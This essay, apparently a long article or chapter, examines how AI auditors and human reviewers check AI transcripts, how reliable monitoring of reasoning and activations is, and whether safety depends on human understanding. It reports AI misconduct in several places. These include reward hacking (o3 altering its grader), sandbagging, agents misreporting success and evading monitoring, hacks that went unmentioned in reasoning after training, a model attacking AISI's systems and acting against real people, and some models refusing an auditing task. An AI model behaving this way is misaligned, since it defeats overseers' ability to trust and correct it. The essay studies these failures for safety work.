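Better instructions may help. In a test from *Who Audits the Auditors?*, persuasion led AI auditors to wrongly report compliance 12 per cent of the time. Reminding them to stay independent and rely on evidence cut this to 4 per cent. Auditors can also err in the opposite direction. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors with simple rewards, and the auditors learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established.

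The investigators also had no protection against an analyst that lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it misled them on purpose, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Cotra told Patel that it would have been very hard to detect if the model had avoided raising the most worrying material, and that their method was "completely not robust to that".

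This risk is greater when an analysis agent reports that something never happened, because it can't point to a passage for a person to check, as it could if it reported that an agent planned to deceive someone. The search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. That may well be correct, but it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having recognised every warning in 1,300 very long transcripts, and the same model had overlooked falsified entries in an earlier search.

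Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful, better calibrated reports. But they also say that without AI, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. They are less confident in the result than they are for simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

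The comparison with a human researcher is a judgment based on experience, because nobody has had people analyse the same transcripts. Still, the investigators reported their tools' failures in detail, even though they had reason to want the tools to look good.

### AI auditors against human labels

In a real incident, nobody has a complete list of what the analysts should have found. METR built such a list for a different set of records, *MALT* (2025), which contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. People reviewed 2,690 of them and labelled 1,014 as harmless and 1,676 as showing some behaviour of interest.

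In October 2026, Hall and Thompson used these labels to test AI auditors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*). They focused on two kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to get a good score, as when OpenAI's o3 altered the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, for example to hide a dangerous ability.

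An auditor can catch more misbehaviour by flagging more doubtful cases, so Hall and Thompson compared the auditors at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5 per cent of harmless transcripts. The best ones caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging. A year earlier, METR's best auditors had caught 80 to 90 per cent of misbehaviour at the same false-alarm rate. Two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the task. Different instructions might have avoided this, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording to make their results comparable with METR's.

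The sandbagging result probably overstates how well the auditors can detect sandbagging. METR searched its records for natural sandbagging and found none, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model remove references to this instruction from the written reasoning. METR warns that the resulting examples are often obvious. Auditors also did much better at spotting sandbagging when they could see the reasoning, because a deliberately poor answer can look like an honest failure. The results hardly changed when METR made the reasoning vaguer or shorter, or mixed languages in it, but a model that wrote nothing about its intentions would be harder to catch.

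The reward hacking was real, and nobody had asked for it. But METR had found these cases through keyword searches, surprising scores and automatic classification, followed by human review. Any kind of cheating that escaped all of these methods would be missing from the test. The test therefore shows only that the auditors can match people at finding the kinds of cheating that people and their tools can already find.

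### Fifty thousand alarms

A 5 per cent rate of false alarms becomes a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company has a million transcripts and 0.1 per cent of them are bad. An auditor that catches 80 per cent of the 1,000 bad transcripts raises 800 true alarms. It also flags 5 per cent of the 999,000 harmless ones, which adds 49,950 false alarms. Only one in 63 of the 50,750 flagged transcripts is bad, and a person reading them all at five minutes each would need more than 4,200 hours, or about two working years.

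The same auditor is far more useful when misbehaviour is common:

| Bad transcripts (per cent) | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25 |
| 20 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 80 |

The middle row is close to the rates found in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. The 0.1 per cent in the top row is an assumption, but the behaviours that worry safety researchers most may be even rarer. For half of the alarms in that row to be true, the auditor would have to flag only 0.08 per cent of harmless transcripts, about a sixtieth of the rate in the test.

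Reading long runs of false alarms also makes people worse at spotting true ones. As Voss recounts, Jeremy Wolfe reported in *Nature* in 2005 that trained observers missed about 7 per cent of targets in images when targets were common, and 30 per cent or more when they were rare. A reviewer who missed 30 per cent of the 800 true alarms would confirm 560 of the 1,000 bad transcripts.

Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are not suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. An estimate does not require anyone to read every alarm. If *r* is the share of transcripts that the auditor flags, *s* the share of bad ones it catches and *f* the share of harmless ones it flags, then the share of transcripts that are bad is

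*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This works well for common behaviours. Suppose the company believes that *f* is 5 per cent when it is 5.1 per cent. If 20 per cent of transcripts are bad, the formula gives 20.1 per cent, which is close enough. But if 0.1 per cent are bad, it gives 0.23 per cent, more than twice the true figure. About a thousand harmless transcripts are too few to measure *f* that precisely, and *f* may also differ between METR's tasks and a company's own. So for rare behaviours, the auditor's count is a poor estimate of prevalence unless people also check a sample of the alarms.

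### What a clean spot check proves

Spot checks can limit how much error there is in the analysts' reports. Suppose a share *e* of the reports contain an error, and a person checks *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that she finds nothing wrong is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If she finds no errors in the *n* reports she checks, she can rule out any error rate *e* that would have made this outcome less than 5 per cent likely. The cutoff is about *e* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 100 clean checks, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 per cent of the reports contain an error. After 1,000, the limit is about 0.3 per cent.

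METR staff reviewed about a hundred of the transcripts in which a model had edited the reasoning, and found no incorrect edits. If they picked these at random, the error rate is probably below 3 per cent. That still allows for about 130 faulty edits among the 4,426 transcripts with reasoning.

The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error she comes across. If she recognises only a share *d* of them, each check has a chance of *ed* of turning something up, and the limit becomes

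*e* < 3 / (*nd*)

If a reviewer notices only half of the errors, 100 checks that turn up none show only that the error rate is below 6 per cent. In the METR and Redwood investigation, messages and pieces of reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context, so a quick look would have caught only a small share of the errors.

Checking fewer reports more carefully can therefore give a lower limit. Suppose a person has five hours, and she notices 20 per cent of errors in a five-minute check and 90 per cent in a fifteen-minute one. If she found no errors, 60 quick checks would give a limit of 25 per cent, while 20 slow ones would give about 17 per cent. Planting errors, which can test how well an overseer judges an AI's work, would also provide an estimate of *d*.

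For some errors *d* is close to zero, so more checks don't help. If a report quotes a transcript accurately but leaves out the next sentence, someone who checks only the quotation will find nothing wrong. Checking what the reports contain also won't show what is missing from all of them. To find that, she has to start from the raw records and see whether the reports cover what she finds there, as the investigators did with their random messages.

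In Wijk and colleagues' final check of 100 messages, one could not be linked to any agent in the data. That one failure raises the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of unlinked messages from 3 to about 4.7 per cent. They say that the agents in their data wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, but the sample only just supports 95 per cent.

Random selection is essential for estimating how often AI analysts make mistakes. The investigators read some randomly chosen passages, but analysis agents had selected most of what they read. The agent-selected passages could confirm that particular events took place, but they could not put an upper limit on the error rate in the thousand pages of analysis, because an agent that misunderstood a transcript might never have selected the passage that would reveal its mistake.

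### Where an hour of reading goes furthest

A person with only a few hours can add more by checking a random sample of the raw records than by reading more of what the agents have already read. This can reveal that the whole analysis rests on incomplete data. She should choose the sample with a simple program that she controls, after the analysis agents have finished, because an analyst that knew which records she would check could take more care with those.

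Random reading is a poor way to find rare misbehaviour, however. In the million-transcript example, she would have to read about 3,000 at random for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 1,000 bad ones. Reading flagged transcripts would turn up bad ones about 16 times as fast, but it would not reveal the 200 that the auditor missed, which make up only about one in 4,700 of the unflagged transcripts. She could measure the auditor's miss rate with less reading by adding some bad transcripts of her own to the pile, as in audits with planted behaviours.

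When much depends on a few claims, her time is best spent tracing them back to the raw records. Greenblatt says the investigators manually checked the most important claims as well as they could, and tried to get the agents to set out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to follow. Setting them out clearly makes each check quicker and may also raise *d*, because gaps in an argument are easier to see when the evidence is next to each step.

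An outside record is especially valuable. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators and their agents estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from the others. Over about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds. But known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly covered easy cases. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

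They then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The method had estimated times for ten of these, and all ten estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. A sample of ten can't on its own rule out large errors in as many as a quarter of cases. But unlike the 139,000 tests, this check used times that the method had not produced.

A second AI analyst can reduce how much a person has to read. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the researchers wrote their criteria with help from Claude Fable. They tried the criteria on 100 random runs, checked severe cases by hand and revised the criteria. They then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sceptically verify the cases flagged as severe. Suppose that a verifier in the earlier example confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 720 true alarms and about 2,500 false ones, which a person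 could read in about 270 hours instead of 4,200.

The saving will be much smaller if the verifier makes the same mistakes as the auditor, as copies of one model tend to do. The analysis agent that reviewed the misleading write-up about Hugging Face ran on the same model as the agent that wrote it, and the review made the write-up worse. A verifier from another developer is more likely to disagree when it should, although models from different developers can also share blind spots. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

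CAISI (2025), the US government's centre for testing AI models, used three models to look for cheating in its evaluations because it had too many transcripts for people to review. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. As in the sabotage audit, an average can hide the most important evidence. If one model gives a 10 and the others give 1, the average is 4 and the case isn't reported. A person looking for rare failures could usefully read such disagreements first, because at least one of the models must be wrong.

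All of these checks depend on records that people can read. Greenblatt considers it lucky that the agents in the July incident reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, and expects that future models may do most or all of their reasoning in their activations. A person could trace a claim about such a model's motives only as far as an activation decoder's description, and would then have to judge whether that description was accurate.

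## Whether safety depends on human understanding

People check AI systems slowly and often badly. If programs could do this better, safety researchers would need a reason to keep human understanding as a goal. One possible reason is that AI will be more dangerous if nobody understands it, and three arguments support this view. They differ on whether a person has to understand the model, the tool that examined it, or only the test that the tool passed.

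### Who checks the checker

A judge model that scores transcripts for deception can be wrong, and so can a second model that checks the judge. This leads to the regress argument:

1. Nobody should rely on a tool without a reason to think it works.
2. A second tool's approval is a good reason only if somebody has grounds to rely on the second tool.
3. The chain of tools has to end somewhere.
4. So it has to end with a person who understands something.

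Developers already use chains like this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment in the company's models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and includes Claude's review of that argument. Wijk and colleagues had an OpenAI model analyse the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and might not have noticed if the model had lied.

The obvious objection is that a chain can end in a test with known answers. A cook can rely on a mercury thermometer without knowing why mercury expands, as long as it reads 0°C in melting ice and 100°C in boiling water. Audits of models with planted behaviours are tests of this kind. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. AISI has also checked an automatic monitor for cheating against examples that people had found by hand, to estimate how many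 cases the monitor misses, and it treats the monitor's counts as minimums.

Checking a tool against a few known answers may not prove much, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems, and reported three. In August, while preparing files for METR, staff found relevant transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

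As with clean spot checks, four successes are only weak evidence that the scan is reliable. A scan that misses half of all incidents would still have about a 6 per cent chance of finding all four. These incidents also all happened in tests built by the same outside company, and the scan may be worse at finding other kinds.

A proof can end the chain more firmly. Suppose a small network sets the dose for a medical pump. A mathematician might be able to prove that the dose stays below a safe limit for every permitted input, and a short program that people have read in full could check each step of the proof. Nobody would have to know how the network chooses a dose. But somebody has to write down the statement to prove, and nobody knows how to express "this model does not deceive its users" as a statement about the billions of numbers that make up the model.

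| Question | What can end the chain | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did an agent contact an outside computer? | Known cases, including planted ones | Whether the records are complete |
| Does the dose stay below a limit for every permitted input? | A proof | Whether the limit is right |
| Can a tool find hidden goals that experimenters planted? | The experimenters' own records | Very little |
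| Does a new model have a hidden goal of its own? | Nothing yet | Whether natural goals resemble planted ones |

So the argument doesn't show that somebody has to understand the model. For the first three questions, it is enough to understand the test or the proof. The last question is harder because the auditor has to decide whether a tool that worked in tests will work on something new, and it helps to know how the tool works. Someone who knows that a thermometer contains mercury, which boils at 357°C, won't trust it in a furnace, but the cook couldn't learn this from two correct readings. Similarly, a probe might catch every lie in a test, but an auditor who knew that it responds to false statements could predict that it would miss a model that misleads people by leaving things out.

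Human understanding needs checking too, because a researcher can be wrong about a circuit. Wang and colleagues trusted their explanation of a circuit partly because it let them predict a mistake that the model then made. But a researcher can also use her understanding to decide which new test to run, and that matters most when no existing test resembles the real problem.

### Problems that nobody wrote down

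A program can check for a problem that somebody has described, but developers can't describe in advance everything they would object to. Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need explanations for the same reason. A person can often recognise a new kind of problem without a definition. If this is right, a check that involves no people will miss some problems that a person would have caught.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe a problem of this sort in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They studied why a model had acted against real people during a security test at AISI. When they recreated the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of a simulation. A program that searched the reasoning for an intention to harm real people could easily have failed to flag it, whereas someone who followed the reasoning would notice that the conclusion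 was unjustified.

Once a person has recognised a problem, though, she can write it down. Järviniemi and colleagues now recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A program could apply that rule to far more transcripts than people could. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, which would take one person about 380 working years at five minutes each.

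People also miss problems, especially if they have come to rely on an AI system's explanations. A person isn't always the first to notice something new, either. In one AISI evaluation, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible, and the model tried to cheat. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert.

Defenders of the argument can reply that somebody still has to recognise the first case, and that some failures are too serious for developers to wait until one happens. This is a good reason to keep people looking at raw records. But they don't need to understand the model's internals to do this, because Järviniemi and colleagues found the faulty reasoning in ordinary text.

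The weakest premise is that a program can find only what somebody has described. This holds for a formula or a keyword search, but a language model can follow an instruction such as "report anything a reasonable person would object to". It has learned a great deal about what people object to from its training text, so it may recognise problems that nobody listed. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* bans language models as judges in its scoring, which is one reason its approach may work only for well-specified objectives.

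So the argument depends on whether people notice things that AI readers overlook, and there is little evidence either way. Wijk and colleagues' AI analysts often took the side of the agents they were reading about, which suggests they may miss problems that a person would notice. In a fair test, experimenters would hide several unusual kinds of misconduct in a set of transcripts, without telling the readers what to look for, and compare what people and AI systems report in the same number of hours or at the same cost.

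### When outside evidence fails

Auditors learn most of what they know about a model from outside, by watching its behaviour in tests and reading the reasoning it writes while it works. Many researchers expect this to stop being enough:

1. A model's behaviour in tests and its written reasoning are becoming less reliable as evidence.
2. A model can't disguise its activations as easily.
3. So auditors need to examine activations as well.

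In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. Their answers might reveal something, but nobody would rely on them.

The evidence for the first premise has grown since then. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. One problem is that models suspect they are being tested. In 96 per cent of cases in an AISI test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some properties are weakening faster than AISI expected. In May, *Loss of Oversight*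 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had already concluded from interviews with 25 experts that much current oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened.

A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic reports that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states showed that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

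Written reasoning also has problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommended that developers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but warned that it might not stay useful. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some early reassurance in March 2026. It found that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, so they would have had trouble hiding a plan.

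By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) was less reassuring. It found that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can improve models' control over what they do write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models AISI tested was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving out content when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

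Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case in which training made a model's written reasoning less informative. During a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

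Suppose the model had begun with 1,000 hacks, 112 of them silent. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, it would end with 1,260, about 459 of them silent. Someone who counted the hacking words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

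The damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model for reasoning that helps to predict its own output. The reward uses mutual information. If *R* is the reasoning and *Y* the output, then

I(*R*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *R*)

Here H(*Y*) is a reader's uncertainty about the output before she sees the reasoning, and H(*Y* | *R*) is her uncertainty afterwards. If a model gives an unsafe answer half of the time, H(*Y*) is 1 bit. If the reasoning lets her predict both safe and unsafe answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, H(*Y* | *R*) is about 0.47 bits, so reading it has reduced her uncertainty by about 0.53 bits.

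This training improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, including one that had learned to fool a monitor. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning. These results are a serious objection to giving up on outside evidence. But the formula doesn't require that people can read the reasoning. If a model put an odd word in front of every unsafe answer, the word would carry as much information as a plain statement that the answer was unsafe, and a person who hadn't learned the code would miss its meaning.

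The second premise, that activations are harder to disguise, is plausible for now, because training rewards models for text that people approve of but usually does not reward them for their activations. But if developers penalised models for suspicious activations, the models might learn to hide their plans there too, as Google's model did in its reasoning.

Even if both premises are true, they support looking inside the model but don't establish that people have to do it. Anthropic's figure of 43 per cent came from an automated white-box process in which an investigator used interpretability tools to review each transcript and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. The figure counts only transcripts that scored 6 or more, where the evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to something it did. People can learn from this figure, without examining any activations themselves, that the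 model often suspects it is being tested.

The conclusion that people have to examine some activations themselves depends on a further premise, that programs can't be trusted to read activations unless somebody understands what the programs are reading. The regress and the problem of unstated aims are reasons to believe this premise. The third argument makes those two more urgent but can't replace them.

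### Explanations small enough for a person

All three arguments assume that people can understand a large model well enough for that understanding to be useful. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) disputes this in a critique of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model from its neurons and circuits upwards. An advanced model fills terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, a compression of at least a billion to one. The essay argues that if such a short description could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model.

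Compression also loses exceptions. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and the model may be dangerous in those cases. If an explanation correctly predicts 99.9 per cent of a chatbot's answers, it still misses a million in every billion, and a single one of those might cause a disaster. The psychologist Bob Rehder has warned that a person with a neat explanation may also stop looking for exceptions.

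The essay backs this up with the field's record:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. Many looked convincing, but a 2020 paper found that the maps from this method hardly changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, which vanished when researchers used a different set of sentences.
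- At DeepMind, researchers spent months finding the components that the model Chinchilla used for one task. The components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the format of the question.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. DeepMind made them a lower priority in March 2025.

No short text can replace the whole model, but an auditor usually has a narrower question, such as why the model inserted a vulnerability into one program. The answer may be short even if a full account of the model would be very long, so the argument about size is weaker than it looks. Similarly, a chess player can explain a good move in a sentence, although nobody can write down rules that always find one.

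The essay still leaves room for some human understanding. It recommends working from the top down, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. In representation engineering, its preferred approach, researchers look for patterns across many neurons and strengthen or weaken traits such as honesty. But a high-level description also leaves out exceptions, so the essay's own objection applies to it. Rare failures are a problem for every method that summarises a model, and people are at a particular disadvantage because they can hold so little in mind.

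The essay also put the practical returns from interpretability at close to zero. That estimate is now out of date, since agents using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' decoder have found a planted goal without seeing any training data. However, agents rather than people did the reading in those audits, so the result strengthens the case for white-box tools much more than the case for human understanding.

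### Understanding against measurable progress

Another objection is that understanding takes too long and simpler methods often work. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël argued that for almost anything researchers want to do with interpretability, they would probably do better without it.

Charbel-Raphaël, who wrote the post, later graded it claim by claim. In that review, Charbel-Raphaël judged that the post was probably wrong to predict that interpretability research would speed up dangerous AI, and that it had been too dismissive of the value of understanding models better. Sparse autoencoders had also worked surprisingly well. But Charbel-Raphaël still couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. Auditors could find deception much more simply without such techniques,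 and finding a feature that represents lies doesn't show whether the model is lying, because an honest model also has to represent what a lie is.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team came to a similar view of its own work. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole models. It would choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, but they should then check their findings on a proxy task.

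In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team's leader, Neel Nanda, gave an example from Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests. Researchers can influence this recognition by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations. In that work, simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Finding the pattern requires some knowledge of the model, but far less than a full account of how it recognises a test.

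Richard Ngo wrote the best-known reply to Charbel-Raphaël in the comments on the 2023 post. He argued that nobody can list the uses of a breakthrough before it happens. People who studied electricity before they knew what it was could not have described its applications, and Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Charbel-Raphaël wanted AI to be safe by design, and Ngo answered that this requires knowing what goes on inside a network. Ngo agreed, though, that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability.

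A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the same point about Newton and Darwin, and added that either would have struggled even more if limited to plans likely to work within ten years. These examples show that demanding early results can rule out valuable science, but not that interpretability is like mechanics or evolution, because most research programmes that were expected to produce results later and never did have been forgotten.

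In 2026, a blogger named yogesh attacked the compromise itself in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Working with a model's internals takes extra time, so if researchers judge interpretability only by a safety score, it is at a disadvantage against black-box methods. The projects that survive will be the ones that raised the score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. As an example, yogesh points to decoders that describe activations in words. They add little to understanding because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description. They may also be unsafe to rely on, because they may describe thoughts the model never had. The post concludes that researchers should commit to either understanding or safety.

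The warning is reasonable, but a proxy task can also measure understanding. For example, a team that adopted the prediction test Kim and colleagues suggest would have a number to improve while still working on human understanding. The risk yogesh describes arises when a program could do well at every task while the researchers learn nothing.

### No method may reliably find deception

Many supporters of interpretability have argued that it is the only reliable way to detect a deceptive AI, because such an AI could fake its behaviour but not its thoughts. Nanda used to believe this but argued against it in 2025. Testing a model's behaviour and examining its internals both have serious flaws, and Nanda thinks that supporters have been much stricter about the flaws of behavioural testing.

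Current tools miss some features and misdescribe others. Researchers have no complete account of any large model to compare their explanations with, so it is hard to know how much they have missed. Even a good tool is much better at finding deception than at ruling it out. If an auditor finds no feature that makes a model lie, the model may be honest, or the deception may be in the part she hasn't explained. Nanda doubts that anyone knows whether explaining 99 per cent of a model would be enough.

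Nanda's standard for high reliability is roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to meet it for AI far more intelligent than people. For earlier systems, Nanda would combine many imperfect methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, said that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time could be a real help if other techniques fill the gaps.

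Even a poor method can help if it fails in different cases from the others. A white-box tool that misses half of all deceptive models would still catch half of those that other tests miss, if its failures were independent of theirs. Similarly, a person improves safety if she catches some models that every automated check misses, even if she misses many more overall than they do.

This claim is more modest than the one the regress argument began with. On this view, human understanding is one safeguard among several, and its value depends on how independent people's judgements are from the tools'. Someone who reads only a program's summary will tend to miss whatever the program missed, while running her own experiments on the model would give her a better chance of catching it.

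### Disagreements about facts and about time

Some of these disputes are about facts. AI Frontiers and its critics disagree about whether an explanation simple enough for a person to hold in mind can predict a model's rare failures. Researchers could test this by giving people such explanations and checking their predictions only on unusual cases. Two other factual questions are whether people notice unlisted problems that AI readers miss and whether activations will remain harder to disguise than text. Finding out whether tools that work on planted goals also work on natural ones will take longer, because researchers first need confirmed natural cases to test them on.

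Ngo's disagreement with the pragmatists is largely about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Suppose both accept that ambitious research would take ten years and have a one in three chance of producing a far better way to detect deception. Someone who expects dangerous AI in thirty years should probably fund that research, but someone who expects it in three years should fund probes and monitors that work now, even if she agrees with everything Ngo says about Galileo.

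In his April 2025 essay, Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, three to nine years earlier. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. But the company had found only about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

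Amodei calls this a race, and wants to speed up interpretability research and slow down the development of more powerful AI. He argues that more researchers should work on interpretability, and that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, part of which they could use to understand their models better. Charbel-Raphaël also wants more time, but would use it to improve coordination and build a stronger safety culture, and would wait a couple of decades before reconsidering whether people are ready to align advanced AI. Both think people don't understand these systems well enough, but they disagree about whether interpretability research is the best use of the time left.

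AI could shorten the wait by doing the research. Nanda says the equivalent of thousands of years of expert work in a data centre is too unusual to forecast, but allows that it might bring breakthroughs. Ten years of research might then take months. But people would still have to learn the results at their own speed, and pressure to finish quickly would leave little reason to produce an explanation they could follow.

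## Human understanding, authority and accountability

If automated tools became better than people at finding dangerous behaviour in AI models, and everyone had good reason to believe it, most of the case for human understanding as a means to safety would disappear. Two arguments would remain. People who can't follow the reasons for a decision can't effectively object to it, whatever their formal powers. And when a tool finds something wrong, a court, a regulator or a company's board still has to decide what to do about it.

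### Power without reasons

A city council might use an AI system to allocate its flats and let councillors overrule any decision. If the system turns down a family and gives only a priority score calculated from several hundred factors, the family can't object properly, because they have no specific reason to challenge as false, irrelevant or less important than something else. The councillors can't tell from the scores which decisions to overrule either, so they will probably approve nearly everything and no longer control who gets a flat, even though they still have the power to overrule.

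A more accurate system wouldn't solve this, because some of the questions have no correct answer. Voters and the people they elect should decide, for example, whether a family with a sick child comes before one that has waited six years. The system might consistently apply a rule that voters would reject if they knew about it.

People do accept many decisions they can't follow. Few voters understand how a central bank sets interest rates, but they notice when prices rise and can vote for a change. This works when people can see the results and somebody can tell what caused them, whereas the family sees only its own refusal. The argument from authority is therefore strongest for decisions about individuals and for choices between values, and much weaker for a system that sets the timing of traffic lights.

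### Gradual disempowerment

The councillors' loss of control would matter far more if the same happened in most institutions at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies without any AI system seizing power.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which limits how badly they can treat people. If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. AI systems may also follow existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law. Eventually people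 might be unable to influence events or even secure what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

Loss of understanding contributes to this process. In government, it could happen roughly as follows:

1. Agencies adopt AI systems because they are faster and cheaper than officials, and because rival states are doing the same.
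2. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.
3. Government decisions become too complex for citizens to understand or criticise.
4. Officials can't meaningfully review the decisions either, so they rely on more AI to do it.
5. Elections and oversight boards continue, but they have little effect on how AI systems carry out policy.
6. The state depends less on its citizens, so it loses less by ignoring them.

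Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other remedies, requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people, so that people can still navigate law, institutions and science on their own. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of whether people can understand it.

Understanding AI systems may not help much if competition is the main reason people hand control to them. A company director might know that her firm is handing control to AI and do it anyway, because otherwise her rivals will undercut her. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limiting AI's influence would mean giving up some of its benefits, which gives companies and states a reason to evade the limits, and they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. But if people could follow what AI systems were doing, they would have a better chance of noticing the loss of control while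 they could still vote for rules against it. Keeping people involved would also take less time, because they could check decisions faster.

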